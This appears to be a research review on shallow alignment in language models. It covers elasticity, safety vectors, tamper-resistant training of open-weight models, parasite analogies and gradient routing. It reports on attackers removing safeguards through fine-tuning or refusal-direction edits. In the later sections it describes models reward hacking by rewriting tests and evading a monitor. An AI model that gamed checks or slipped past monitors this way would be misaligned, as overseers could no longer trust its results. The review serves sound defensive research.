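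Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation for why alignment is so thin. They call a model elastic if a small amount of further training can return it close to its behaviour before alignment. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, because predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. If the model has to compress several data sets at once, it gives the largest one priority. When further training disturbs the model, the theory predicts roughly that

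|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the alignment data, and each Δ is how far further training moves the model away from the corresponding data set. If there is 100,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, the model moves 100,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more.

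Their experiments fit the general pattern. When they trained aligned models in the opposite direction, performance fell quickly until the models were close to their pretrained behaviour, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data. During further training, the examples that produce the largest gradients cause more of the return to pretrained behaviour (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, 2026).

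The exact ratio is less certain, because the theory assumes that the model trains on all the data together. Fine-tuning comes last and usually includes none of the pretraining text, so the result should depend on the learning rate and the order of training as well as the amount of data. Elasticity also doesn't explain why 10 safety examples can restore refusals, since restoring them moves the model away from its pretrained behaviour. A better explanation might be that pretraining gives the model lasting concepts of harm, refusal and kinds of speaker, while later training mostly adjusts which of these concepts control its answers. If so, a value that exists only as such an adjustment will be easy to lose and to restore.

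### Keeping safety updates separate

Mixing safety examples into the new training data can partly offset the loss of safety from further training. Qi and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 250 to 1,000 safety examples added to the data, the rate still rose to about 20–22%.

Another approach is to keep the harmful mechanism out of training, as Nadaf did by erasing directions from the activations. That prevented broad misalignment, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf notes that this second result is partly automatic, because the same alignment score measured both. Small differences in method can also reverse the effect. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which pushing activations away from the persona direction during training, instead of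 erasing it, raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the push.

A developer could also let the damage happen and add safety back afterwards as a separate update. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, start with an aligned model and train a copy of it to comply with harmful requests. Subtracting the copy's weights from the original's gives a "safety vector" Δ, which represents what the copy lost. They then add this vector to any fine-tuned model with the same architecture, one layer at a time:

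new weights = fine-tuned weights + α e⁻ˢ Δ

The factor α sets the size of the safety vector to about a tenth of the change that fine-tuning made. The score s measures how much the vector's main directions in that layer overlap with those of the fine-tuning change, so layers with more overlap get a weaker correction. Wu and colleagues train the harmful copy as if its outputs responded linearly to changes in its weights, because earlier work had found that updates made this way interfere less with each other. They do this to keep the vector as specific to safety as possible.

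They tested the method on three models that other developers had built from Llama 3 for programming, mathematics and medicine. One version changed only the attention weights, and another changed only the blocks of neurons in the middle layers.

| Model | Unsafe answers before (%) | After, attention only (%) | After, neurons only (%) | Task score before (%) | After, attention only (%) | After, neurons only (%) |
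|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 67.4 | 63.2 | 64.4 |
| Mathematics | 47.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 59.7 | 57.8 | 59.6 |
| Medicine | 8.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 73.8 |

This trade-off is much better than the one Ponkshe and colleagues got by removing supposed safety directions from an update. Several rival methods cut the mathematics model's scores to about 3%. The method worked less well on a model based on Mistral, where it reduced unsafe answers from 64.8% to 15%.

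The separation still needed careful tuning. The programming model gave fewer unsafe answers than a standard aligned Llama 3 model only when the safety vector was between about 10% and 14% of the size of the fine-tuning change. A larger vector made the model less safe again. Without the linear training method, 63.7% of answers were unsafe and the programming score was lower.

The results also don't show that safety is confined to one part of the network. Changing only the attention weights worked, and so did changing only the neurons. Similarly, earlier work found that edits to many different attention heads can make a model more truthful. A developer can store the safety vector and apply it separately, but once it has been added to the weights, the next round of fine-tuning can change those weights like any others.

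## Deliberate attacks on a concentrated mechanism

Some parasites survive by changing how their hosts behave. When spiny-headed worms infect gammarids, small shrimp-like crustaceans, the gammarids stop fleeing disturbances in the water. They swim to the surface and cling to solid objects, where they are eaten by birds, the worms' next host. In *Invisible Designers*, Del Giudice (2019) asked how hundreds of millions of years of such attacks might have shaped animal brains. Biologists had mostly studied the parasites' methods and paid little attention to the hosts' defences.

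Infected gammarids are less active, move towards light and escape poorly. A rise in one signalling chemical, serotonin, can cause all of these changes, and injecting healthy gammarids with it reproduces all of them. Several behaviours depend on the same concentrated mechanism, so a parasite that controls it doesn't have to change each behaviour separately.

This doesn't work in every animal. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* makes rats lose their aversion to the smell of cats and raises the production of dopamine, another signalling chemical, in their brains. But when researchers raised dopamine in rodents without the parasite, the animals didn't become attracted to cats and, if anything, became more avoidant. *Toxoplasma* probably also relies on other chemicals, such as testosterone and vasopressin, or on releasing its enzymes in a particular pattern.

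### Four kinds of defence

Del Giudice sorts the possible defences into four kinds. The first is to restrict access to the brain. The blood-brain barrier keeps out many parasites and pumps out dopamine and other chemicals that a parasite elsewhere in the body might use.

The second defense is to make manipulation take more energy. If a host's receptors are less sensitive, a parasite has to produce more of a chemical to get the same effect. The host then has to produce more of its own signaling chemicals too, but a large animal can do this more easily than a microbe can. Most parasites avoid the extra work by making the host produce the chemical.

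A host can also make its signals more complex. In one roundworm, serotonin and a second chemical jointly control egg-laying, so a parasite would need the right combination to manipulate it. Many hormones act in pulses and can have the opposite effect when supplied constantly. The fourth kind of defence, robustness, limits the damage after an attack succeeds. For example, a brain might have several pathways for the same job, or feedback that corrects unusual chemical levels.

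Much of this is conjecture. Del Giudice considers costly and complex signals more plausible defences than individual "signatures", in which each animal would use a slightly different chemical code. He also calls speculative the idea that some costly signals are left over from ancient conflicts with parasites, and the idea that large brains are too complex for parasites to control. Most of the proposed defences also have other uses. For instance, pulses may resist noise and carry more information than a steady signal.

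### Modules and bow ties

Modularity is a form of robustness because it contains damage. If separate pathways control feeding, mating and escape, a parasite that takes over one leaves the others working, and it has to attack each pathway to control them all. But if only one module can perform a function, disabling that module removes the function completely. Separate pathways also make it harder for an animal to coordinate its behaviour.

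Many biological systems balance these demands with a bow-tie architecture. Several partly separate pathways feed into a small shared core, the knot of the bow tie, and several others lead out of it. The pathways can evolve fairly independently, while the core lets the animal control the whole system quickly. The core also gives a parasite one place from which to influence the whole system. As this account predicts, parasites tend to target widely shared chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine.

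If a language model computed in one place whether an action would hurt someone, and used the result for medical questions, code and financial advice, a developer could correct all three at once. An attacker could corrupt all three just as easily. Separate copies, like the two sets of addition weights that Csordás and colleagues found, would make both correction and attack harder. Someone who has a model's weights can disable safety behaviour that depends on a concentrated mechanism, such as the refusal direction.

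### Networks that evolve under attack

Salathé and Soyer (2008), in *Parasites lead to evolution of robustness against gene loss*, simulated what happens when parasites repeatedly attack a network's most important parts. Every host started with the same four proteins, in a network that responded to an incoming signal. Hosts could add or remove proteins and links, while each parasite could block one protein and could evolve to block a different one. A host did well if its network still produced the original response during infection.

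The parasites quickly settled on a key protein. In 60% of the runs, the hosts eventually escaped by evolving networks that coped much better with losing a protein. Some had spare proteins, while others were wired to tolerate the loss without them. Across ten starting networks, deleting one protein reduced a host's fitness by an average of 0.35, on a scale where the maximum is 1. In networks that evolved without parasites, the reduction was at least 0.97.

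Varied demands alone didn't produce robustness. When the required response changed every 50 or 200 generations, deleting a protein still caused a loss of 0.80 to 0.85. Robustness did evolve when the environment disabled one protein at a time and occasionally switched which one, with losses of 0.38 to 0.45. In a closer comparison, though, parasites tended to produce stronger robustness. If neural networks behave similarly, training a model on many tasks won't by itself make its values robust to tampering. The training would have to include the kind of disruption the developer wants the model to withstand.

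Salathé and Soyer then removed the parasites from 34 of the evolved populations and let them evolve for another 2,000 generations. Eleven populations lost their robustness completely. Spare proteins tended to disappear because selection no longer favored them, while robust wiring usually remained. Backup mechanisms in a language model might be similarly easy to lose during later training.

The simulated parasites could block only one protein at a time, and even then 40% of the host populations never escaped. More damaging parasites made escape less likely, because they killed off unusual hosts before the population could become diverse. The hosts that did escape under these conditions tended to be more robust.

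Complex signals offer a different kind of protection. *Defensive complexity and the phylogenetic conservation of immune control* (Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom, 2012) analyses a game in which a controller chooses rules for responding to a set of internal signals. An adversary then tries to change the response by raising or lowering the signals. It can produce any signal but doesn't know what the signals do, so it has to learn their effects by trial and error.

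With simple rules, each correct change to a signal benefits the adversary a little, so evolution can find the full attack one step at a time. Chastain and colleagues constructed rules under which changing only some of the signals harms the adversary and changing all of them helps. They proved that the expected number of generations needed to find a successful attack grows exponentially with the number of signals. For example, if each signal has a one in a thousand chance of changing in each generation and partial changes soon die out, a population of a million will produce an attack that requires changing two signals about once per generation, but one that requires changing five only about once in a billion generations.

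This protection depends on the adversary knowing little and making only small changes. Under these rules, an adversary that changed every signal at once would succeed immediately, however it changed them. An earlier version of the work, *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution* (2012), notes that an extremely large population could in principle break the complex rules faster than the simple ones. Someone with a language model's weights is in a much better position than the adversary in this game, because they can examine the model's internal signals and test many changes on private copies.

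*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (Shin and MacCarthy, 2015) models hosts and parasites that both keep changing, much like cuckoos and the birds whose eggs they imitate. Parasites did well when their pattern of gene activity matched a host's, and hosts did well when the patterns differed. Under strong selection, both populations repeatedly switched between one pattern and its opposite.

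A single mutation could usually cause the switch, but the links where this was possible were scattered across the network. When a mutation used up one sensitive link, another tended to appear elsewhere. Eventually, a network shared little more of its sensitive links with its ancestors than chance would predict. A released language model lacks the protection of these shifting links, because its weights stay the same while an attacker studies them.

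Modularity didn't increase in any version of this model. Shin and MacCarthy also tried the alternating goals from Kashtan and Alon's circuit experiment, and modularity didn't increase there either. But their networks' average score on that task never exceeded 75%, which a network could reach on either goal by always giving the same answer. The networks may never have learned the subtasks, so this result is only weak evidence against the claim that modularly varying goals increase modularity.

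### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers who publish a model's weights have begun to build comparable defences into the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the aim as making a safeguard take nearly as much effort to remove as retraining the model would. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen such methods in *A Few Steps Further*. They note that an attacker usually wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can work by preventing either.

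Twelve of the methods are mainly designed to stop the model from becoming harmful, an approach Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. One way is to make refusal depend less on any single internal signal. One method, Vaccine, trains a model to refuse while disturbing its activations. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes another, ReFAT, which simulates removing the model's refusal signal during training. This should lead the model to develop other ways of refusing, much as parasites led the simulated hosts to develop other routes for a signal.

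Some anchoring methods don't spread the safeguard out. LoX strengthens the main directions in which safety training changed the weights. RepNoise makes the activations for harmful answers look more like random noise, so that later training has less to build on. These methods rest on different assumptions about how safety works inside a model, which may not hold for every model. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) caution in *EvalSafetyGap* that explanations of safety training in terms of internal mechanisms are still hypotheses about particular models and interventions.

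Some defences rehearse an attack. During training, the developer simulates an attack on the current parameters θ, which produces a temporary set of parameters θ′. The defence then minimises

loss = L(θ) + λR(θ′)

L(θ) is the ordinary training loss, which keeps the model safe and useful before any attack. R(θ′) penalises an unwanted result after the simulated attack, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. If R is high when the attacked model complies with harmful requests, training favours parameters from which the attack makes little progress. This is the most direct form of tamper-resistant training, and the simulated attack supplies the disruption that the simulated host networks needed.

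R can also be high when the attacked model is still useful. Training then favours parameters from which an attack ruins the model. Zloczower and colleagues call this second approach self-destruction, and three of the fifteen methods use it. One of them, SEAM, ties safety to general ability through the gradients. Suppose gₕ is the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers and g𝒸 is the gradient of its error on ordinary tasks. A small training step of size η that reduces the first error changes the second by about

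−η(gₕ · g𝒸)

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the error on ordinary tasks rises. For example, if both gradients have length 1 and their cosine similarity is −0.5, each unit of progress towards harmful answers adds half a unit of error on ordinary tasks.

Like strong coupling in the toy model, this makes an attack harder but not impossible. The formula also describes only a small step from the released weights, and both gradients can change as the model moves away from them.

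### How long the protection lasts

Tests of these defences are mostly discouraging. Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the fifteen methods to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how harmful the models became as harmful training continued. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one set of runs, all six defended models ended almost exactly as harmful as the same model without a defence.

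Each method was designed around a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated round of training. Nothing guarantees the protection once the model has moved beyond those limits. Springer and colleagues identified a similar problem in accidental drift, where the sensitive directions change during training.

There were exceptions. One anchoring method, VAA, kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout. But the protected model was less capable from the start, scoring 0.43 on general tests against 0.66 for the unprotected version. In another model, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but general ability fell from 0.46 to 0.26, so the attacker would have been left with a much less useful model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and used a single set of harmful data. They also didn't test any method that mainly removes harmful information,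 so the results don't cover every kind of defence.

Hossain and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 21 models with public weights, five of which had extra defences. They tried nine kinds of tampering and counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. Every model had at least one serious weakness, with harmfulness rising above 0.74 out of 1. The worst case is the right measure because an attacker needs only one method that works.

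Developers of new defences often report much better results than outside testers do. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while in outside tests even the best methods resisted only several hundred. Part of the gap comes from testing a defence against the same attack that shaped its design. For two well-known methods, Qi and colleagues found that even a different random seed or training schedule could overturn the original conclusions.

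These defences may still be worth using, because a delay can deter people with little time or skill, and a damaged model is less useful to someone who wants help with a difficult crime. But spreading a safeguard out, or tying it to general ability, has so far delayed attackers more often than it has given lasting protection.

### When the change is a correction

A defence against retraining may also obstruct a developer who has a good reason to change the model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) provides some evidence that this can be avoided. The researchers used a method called TAR to train models to resist relearning hazardous knowledge about biology and chemistry. They then fine-tuned these models on economics and concluded that harmless fine-tuning still worked.

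Learning economics is an easy case because it doesn't require changing the safeguard. Suppose a developer discovers that a model refuses to tell nurses which doses of a medicine are dangerous. The examples that would correct this may look much like an attacker's, and the weights respond to both in the same way. The correction might make little progress against anchoring, or damage the model's other abilities if the defence uses self-destruction. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, since researchers have focused on whether defences stop attacks.

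Medicine may already have a version of this problem. Antidepressants change brain chemistry for the patient's benefit, but they often take weeks to work, and 10–20% of patients suddenly lose the benefit after improving. Del Giudice suggests that some treatments may resemble a parasite's attack closely enough to trigger defences against parasites. Nobody has shown that this is why the drugs fail, and ordinary feedback in the brain could have the same effect.

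Complexity that hinders an attack can also hinder a correction. Chastain and colleagues point out that rules that are hard for a pathogen to exploit may also be hard for immunologists to understand. Similarly, if a developer deliberately scatters a value through a model, it becomes harder to check that the value is the intended one.

Tamper resistance preserves whatever values the model has when the developer applies it, including bad ones. If a model has learned to deceive people in situations that nobody tested, the defence could make that tendency harder to remove. Developers are therefore safer applying the defence late, after thorough testing, and keeping an unprotected copy of the model. They can then correct that copy, reapply the defence and publish a new version. Corrections made this way are slower and more expensive, and they don't reach copies that other people have already downloaded.

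### Who controls later changes

The developer's best protection is often to control access to the weights. If a company keeps them on its own computers, outsiders can send requests to the model but can't edit it directly. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can still inspect their data, add safety examples, test the result and refuse to run it. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences which act during or after fine-tuning generally need this kind of control. Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely on defences built into the model before release.

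Zloczower and colleagues describe the same imbalance in terms of timing. The defender acts once, and the attacker then chooses how to respond and when to stop. The simulated hosts had an advantage because they could keep evolving, whereas an attacker can keep using an old version of a model after its developer publishes a better-defended one.

Two models with identical structures can therefore face very different risks, depending on whether their weights are public. A compact mechanism for a value mostly helps the developer when the weights are private, because the developer can monitor and repair it. If the weights are public, the same mechanism gives attackers a small target. Dispersing the value may lengthen their search, but they can keep searching. Access to the weights makes a bigger difference to the risk than any structural defence has reliably made so far.

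Keeping weights private isn't a complete defence, because someone could steal them, and carefully worded requests can sometimes get around a model's safeguards without changing its weights. Hossain and colleagues also note that the best public models are only several months behind the best private ones, so keeping one model private gives limited protection against the misuse of similar abilities in other models.

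For public models, one alternative is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out material related to biological threats when training models with 6.9 billion parameters. An attacker can't recover knowledge that a model never had, but they can try to teach it to the model. They might also connect the model to a search tool, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists resistance to this as an unsolved problem. Filtering also does little to protect a value such as honesty, which a model needs to have.

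*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that protecting open-weight models by controlling how quickly they can learn harmful behaviour has fundamental limits. It suggests that cryptographic methods and changes to a model's architecture are more promising.

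## Training models to keep a behaviour in one part

Developers who want to edit or protect a behaviour usually have to find where it is in the network first. They could instead decide where to put it before training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that lets chosen data update only chosen parts of a network.

Weight-sparse transformers are designed to make a whole network easier to separate into parts. Gradient routing separates only a few things that matter for safety, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses or a tendency to deceive, and leaves the rest however training arranges it. Supporters call this aim selective modularity and hope it could eventually produce, for example, a capable physics assistant that knows little about human society, computer security or its own situation.

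### How gradient routing works

The developer first sorts the training data into kinds, for example texts about virology and everything else, and reserves part of the network for virology. Each kind of data gets a mask, which holds a number for every parameter: 1 if that kind of data may change the parameter and 0 if it may not. During training, the model makes its predictions as usual, with the reserved part switched on. The masks only affect the updates that follow:

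θ ← θ − η Σₖ mₖ ⊙ ∇Lₖ(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, η is the step size, Lₖ is the error on data of kind k, mₖ is the mask for that kind, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If every mask contains only ones, this is ordinary training. After training, the developer can delete the reserved part by setting its parameters to zero, or use a gate to turn it up or down.

Suppose a network has two blocks, K to keep and R to remove. Each block has one weight for cooking and one for virology, and all four weights start at 0. The model's skill at a subject is the sum of its two weights for that subject, and the error is half the squared distance between that sum and 1. Ordinary training raises both weights for a subject at the same rate, so all four end at ½, and deleting R halves both skills. Now suppose the masks let cooking texts update only K and virology texts update only R. K's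 cooking weight and R's virology weight both reach 1, and the other two stay at 0. Deleting R then removes the virology skill entirely and leaves the cooking skill unchanged.

### Absorption

If the labels were perfect, the developer could get much the same result by leaving the virology texts out of the training data. In practice, some texts will have no label. Suppose a classifier labels only half of the virology texts, and the developer discards that half. K still learns from the other half, and its virology weight eventually reaches 1.

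With routing, the labelled texts update only R and the unlabelled ones update both blocks, so R's virology weight rises twice as fast as K's, and training ends with R at ⅔ and K at ⅓. Training on the labelled texts first works even better, because R reaches 1 before the unlabelled ones arrive. The model then already predicts the unlabelled ones correctly, so there is no error left to change K.

Once the reserved part has learned a feature from labelled data, it also handles similar unlabelled data, so the rest of the network doesn't need to learn that feature. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

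Absorption works only if the reserved part is active on the unlabelled data. If a gate switches R off for every text without a virology label, predictions on those texts depend on K alone, and K's virology weight rises to 1. DEMix, an older design, has this weakness because it gives each labelled kind of data its own block of neurons and uses only one block at a time. When some of the unwanted data had no label, deleting the DEMix block reserved for the unwanted data improved the model's predictions on that data.

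The same group found an example of absorption in a model with 303 million parameters. During training, they routed updates for the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. The words most closely associated with that number later included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the group hadn't routed updates for any of them. Increasing the number while the model ran made the model write about California.

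In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) looked for absorption in the gradients. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, routing the Spanish to a reserved part. After training, they turned the masks off and measured how strongly new examples would change each part. Spanish text mainly changed the reserved part, as absorption predicts. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from both languages, so the size of the updates can't fully explain why the rest learned so little Spanish.

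### Removing knowledge

Most experiments with gradient routing have tried to remove knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those that mentioned forests or trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, routing removed more than filtering did. Routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and routing more data worsened it further. When all the forest stories were labelled, filtering was more robust than routing to retraining on forest stories.

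They also trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "influenza" and "pathogens", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the model's error by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a little training on web text and then on two of the hazardous texts, these increases fell to 0.18 and 0.03. The lasting damage was therefore small but fairly specific to hazardous biology. It was almost as large when the group left the 20 routed words out of the measurement, so the damage extended beyond those words.

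Shilov and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients at activations, which also distorts the training of earlier layers and lets some of the unwanted data affect parameters outside the reserved part. The new method calculates every gradient normally, then discards the masked updates. It also switches off the reserved part for some of the safe text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it.

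The bilingual model had 64 million parameters, with one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer reserved for Spanish. In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the reserved part was deleted, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models had less of this leakage, although even the largest model compared was tiny.

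A harder test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The same group compared their method with a weak filter, which left out articles about biology, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. They measured each model's performance by how much computation an ordinary model would need to match it. A loss of 38%, for example, means an ordinary model could do as well with 38% less computation.

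| Method | Loss on biology (%) | Loss on related subjects (%) | Loss on general knowledge (%) | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96 | 7 | −10 | 325 |
| Strict filter | 95–96 | 67 | −15 | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 | 350 |

Both filtered models improved on general knowledge because the saved computation was used to train them on the remaining articles. Gradient masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and kept much more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did.

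The last column shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to match an ordinary model's knowledge of biology. The model treated with RMU, a method that tries to remove knowledge after training, needed only 50 steps. The gradient-masked model needed as many steps as the strictly filtered one, which suggests that the knowledge was really gone. But part of the delay may have come from the gradient-masked model's slightly worse general ability. In the later stages, it relearned biology similarly to a weakly filtered model of equal general ability.

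A developer may also want to keep the removable part available to some users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp to a model with 800 million parameters. A vetted virologist could use the model with the virology module switched on, while everyone else used it with that module switched off. Training one modular model costs about a fifth as much as training five models on filtered data.

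The group first tested the idea on children's stories, with a module for each of four topics. With a topic's module switched on, the model did as well on that topic as an ordinary model after 95% of its training, compared with 96% for a separately trained filtered model. Without the module, the score on one topic fell to 61%, compared with 65% under filtering. Both of these lower scores are still fairly high, probably because stories on other topics teach most of the same language. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the modules still matched filtering closely, and the loss of the removed knowledge grew with model size.

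### Routing motives

A model that knows nothing about viruses can still have bad values, and the evidence on motives is more limited than the evidence on knowledge. The first evidence came from a very small network that Cloud and colleagues trained to move around a five-by-five grid. One square held a diamond and another a ghost. The network was supposed to reach the diamond, but the trainers could only sometimes check which square it had reached. The network could tell in advance which squares they would check.

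With ordinary rewards, the network received +1 for reaching either square, but −1 if the researchers saw it reach the ghost. It learned to avoid the ghost when they were checking and to go to a nearby ghost when they weren't. The routed version had two expert modules and a gate that combined them. When the researchers could see which square the network had reached, they updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to select it. In all other episodes, which were unlabelled, they updated the whole network normally. Both experts remained available in those episodes, so the gate didn't prevent absorption here.

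After training, the researchers used only the diamond expert. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much. This is the clearest case of two motives being kept in separate parts so that the developer can choose between them afterwards. But the world was extremely simple, and Cloud and colleagues warn that a more complex network might not behave coherently with an expert removed.

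In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles and asked it to return a solution and the code that tested it. The model could cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything, removing a rule from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

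The researchers froze the original model and added two adapters, which are small sets of new neurons in every layer. When the monitor detected cheating in an answer, training updated only the "forget" adapter; otherwise, it updated both. The monitor never changed the reward, so the model gained no extra reward by evading it. At the end, the researchers deleted the forget adapter.

Without any intervention, the model learned to cheat on most puzzles. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped rewriting the test to accept anything, but it removed a rule from the test on about 26% of puzzles. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles before the researchers deleted one adapter and on 1.6% afterwards, compared with 4.7% before this training began. It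 also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than at the start. The routing mattered, because when both adapters learned from every answer, deleting one still left the model cheating on about 22% of puzzles.

Absorption may not be the main reason for this success. The model was already earning rewards from cheating the monitor could catch, so it rarely tried other kinds, and the other adapter had little undetected cheating to learn from. Ward and colleagues suggest another possible cause. The forget adapter may make all kinds of cheating more likely during training, in which case undetected cheating would already be more likely and would produce smaller updates. In exploratory experiments with small models, they didn't find the strong separation in gradients that would be expected from absorption.

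The group also trained a model with 32 billion parameters on recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions involved cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed model never did, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest sessions each cheated about 30% of the time. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring such an instruction isn't necessarily desirable. Without the instruction, most methods rarely led to cheating, so the advantage of routing was unclear.

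The forget adapter held a tendency to cheat that was broader than the tricks it was trained on but much narrower than a general disregard for what the user wants. On new programming tasks in a similar format, the 8-billion-parameter model cheated about 40% of the time with the adapter and 10% without it, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly cheated by copying the expected answers into its code, which wasn't possible in the original puzzles. But in four of five versions with a less similar format, the adapter barely increased cheating, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

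*Inoculation Adapters* tests a related method on broader traits. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first trained an adapter on data that showed only an unwanted trait, then froze it. They kept it attached while they trained a new adapter on data that mixed the unwanted trait with a wanted one, then removed the frozen adapter. Because the frozen adapter already produced the unwanted trait, the new one had less to learn about it. The unwanted traits included flattery, hate speech and emergent misalignment. In one case, they used dangerous sports advice in French to try to teach the model to answer in French without making it broadly misaligned.

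Across nine such experiments, the versions that suppressed the unwanted trait most strongly tended to keep less of the wanted one. On average, the results compared well with other methods, but the uncertainty was large. The group also tested prompts resembling an instruction to show the unwanted trait. These prompts often brought the trait back in models that had received such an instruction during training, but had much less effect on models trained with the simplest adapter.

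### An independent module for values

Another proposal puts the value in a module outside the base model. In *Toward Stable Value Alignment*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's activations change too much from one context to another to hold values reliably. They freeze the base model and train the module to monitor it and guide its answers.

The module reads the base model's activations at a middle or late layer, compresses them into 128 or 256 numbers, and scores how harmful the text seems. It then calculates which change to those numbers would make the text score as safer. A second component turns this change into 5 to 10 "bridge tokens", lists of numbers in the same form as the model's activations for a token. The module inserts them after the user's prompt, where the attention heads in later layers can read them, and updates them every five tokens as the model generates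 its answer.

Chen and colleagues tested the module with four base models of up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The models gave harmful answers to 67–77% of the prompts without the module and 14–19% with it. Adding the module to a model with 3 billion parameters lowered its accuracy from 55% to 53% on a test of general knowledge and from 64% to 61% on school mathematics. Generating an answer took 52–65% longer with the module.

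The reported refusal rates are less reliable, because they are based on counting phrases such as "I cannot". In one example, a user asked how to destroy a historical artefact. GPT-2 with the module began its answer with "I cannot recommend it enough" and went on to discuss preservation, and the answer was counted as a refusal.

The base model's weights never change, so bypassing the module restores the model's original behaviour. The group didn't test an attacker who removes the module, but the scores without it make the result easy to predict. Anyone who has the weights could remove it without further training. A company that runs the model on its own computers could keep the module switched on, but the base model might still not follow it. The bridge tokens influence the answer only as far as later layers use them, and some attacks still succeed. The module also misjudges about 10% of cases,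 particularly when role-play or several steps of reasoning hide the harmful purpose.

The word "value" also overstates what the module learns, which is a single score for harmfulness from standard safety data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about honesty or care. Because the module is separate, one kind of correction is easy: a developer could replace the module without retraining the base model. But retraining the base model may change its activations, and the module might no longer read them correctly.

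### Entanglement, cost and further training

The strongest objection to imposing a boundary is that some abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly. Much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon is general biology, so removing it may damage useful knowledge too. Cloud and colleagues accept that some of this damage may be unavoidable, and claim only that routing might reduce it.

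Values are probably harder to separate than knowledge. A developer can label articles about viruses, but honesty matters in documents of every kind. A text that teaches a model to be honest also teaches it vocabulary, facts and reasoning, so routing the whole text to the reserved part would store those there too. If the developer routes only the word "honest", the part may learn to talk about honesty without making the model any more honest.

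Routing can also put useful skills in the part that will be deleted. In Ward and colleagues' method, honest answers update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter may remove some of what the model learned from those answers. In one small sorting task, the model tried to cheat on every problem, so it never produced an honest answer to learn from. The method therefore usually needs extra training with the forget adapter switched off. Without this training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six simple tests, although skipping it made little difference in the arithmetic puzzles.

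The reserved part may learn poorly as well. Shilov and colleagues trained a Wikipedia model with full masking, and before deletion it knew only as much biology as an ordinary model would learn with 85% less computation. This doesn't matter if the developer plans to delete the part, but it would matter a great deal if the part were meant to hold the model's values. With looser masks, the model knew more biology before deletion, and deletion still removed that knowledge effectively. Roland and colleagues control the same trade-off by choosing how often data for a special module may also update the rest of the model.

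There is little direct evidence on whether an imposed boundary lasts if the developer keeps the part and continues training without masks. The relearning experiments don't test this, because the part had already been deleted. The gradients in the bilingual model are somewhat encouraging, since Spanish text still mainly changed the reserved part when the masks were off. But those measurements covered single examples, and small leaks could add up over a long training run.

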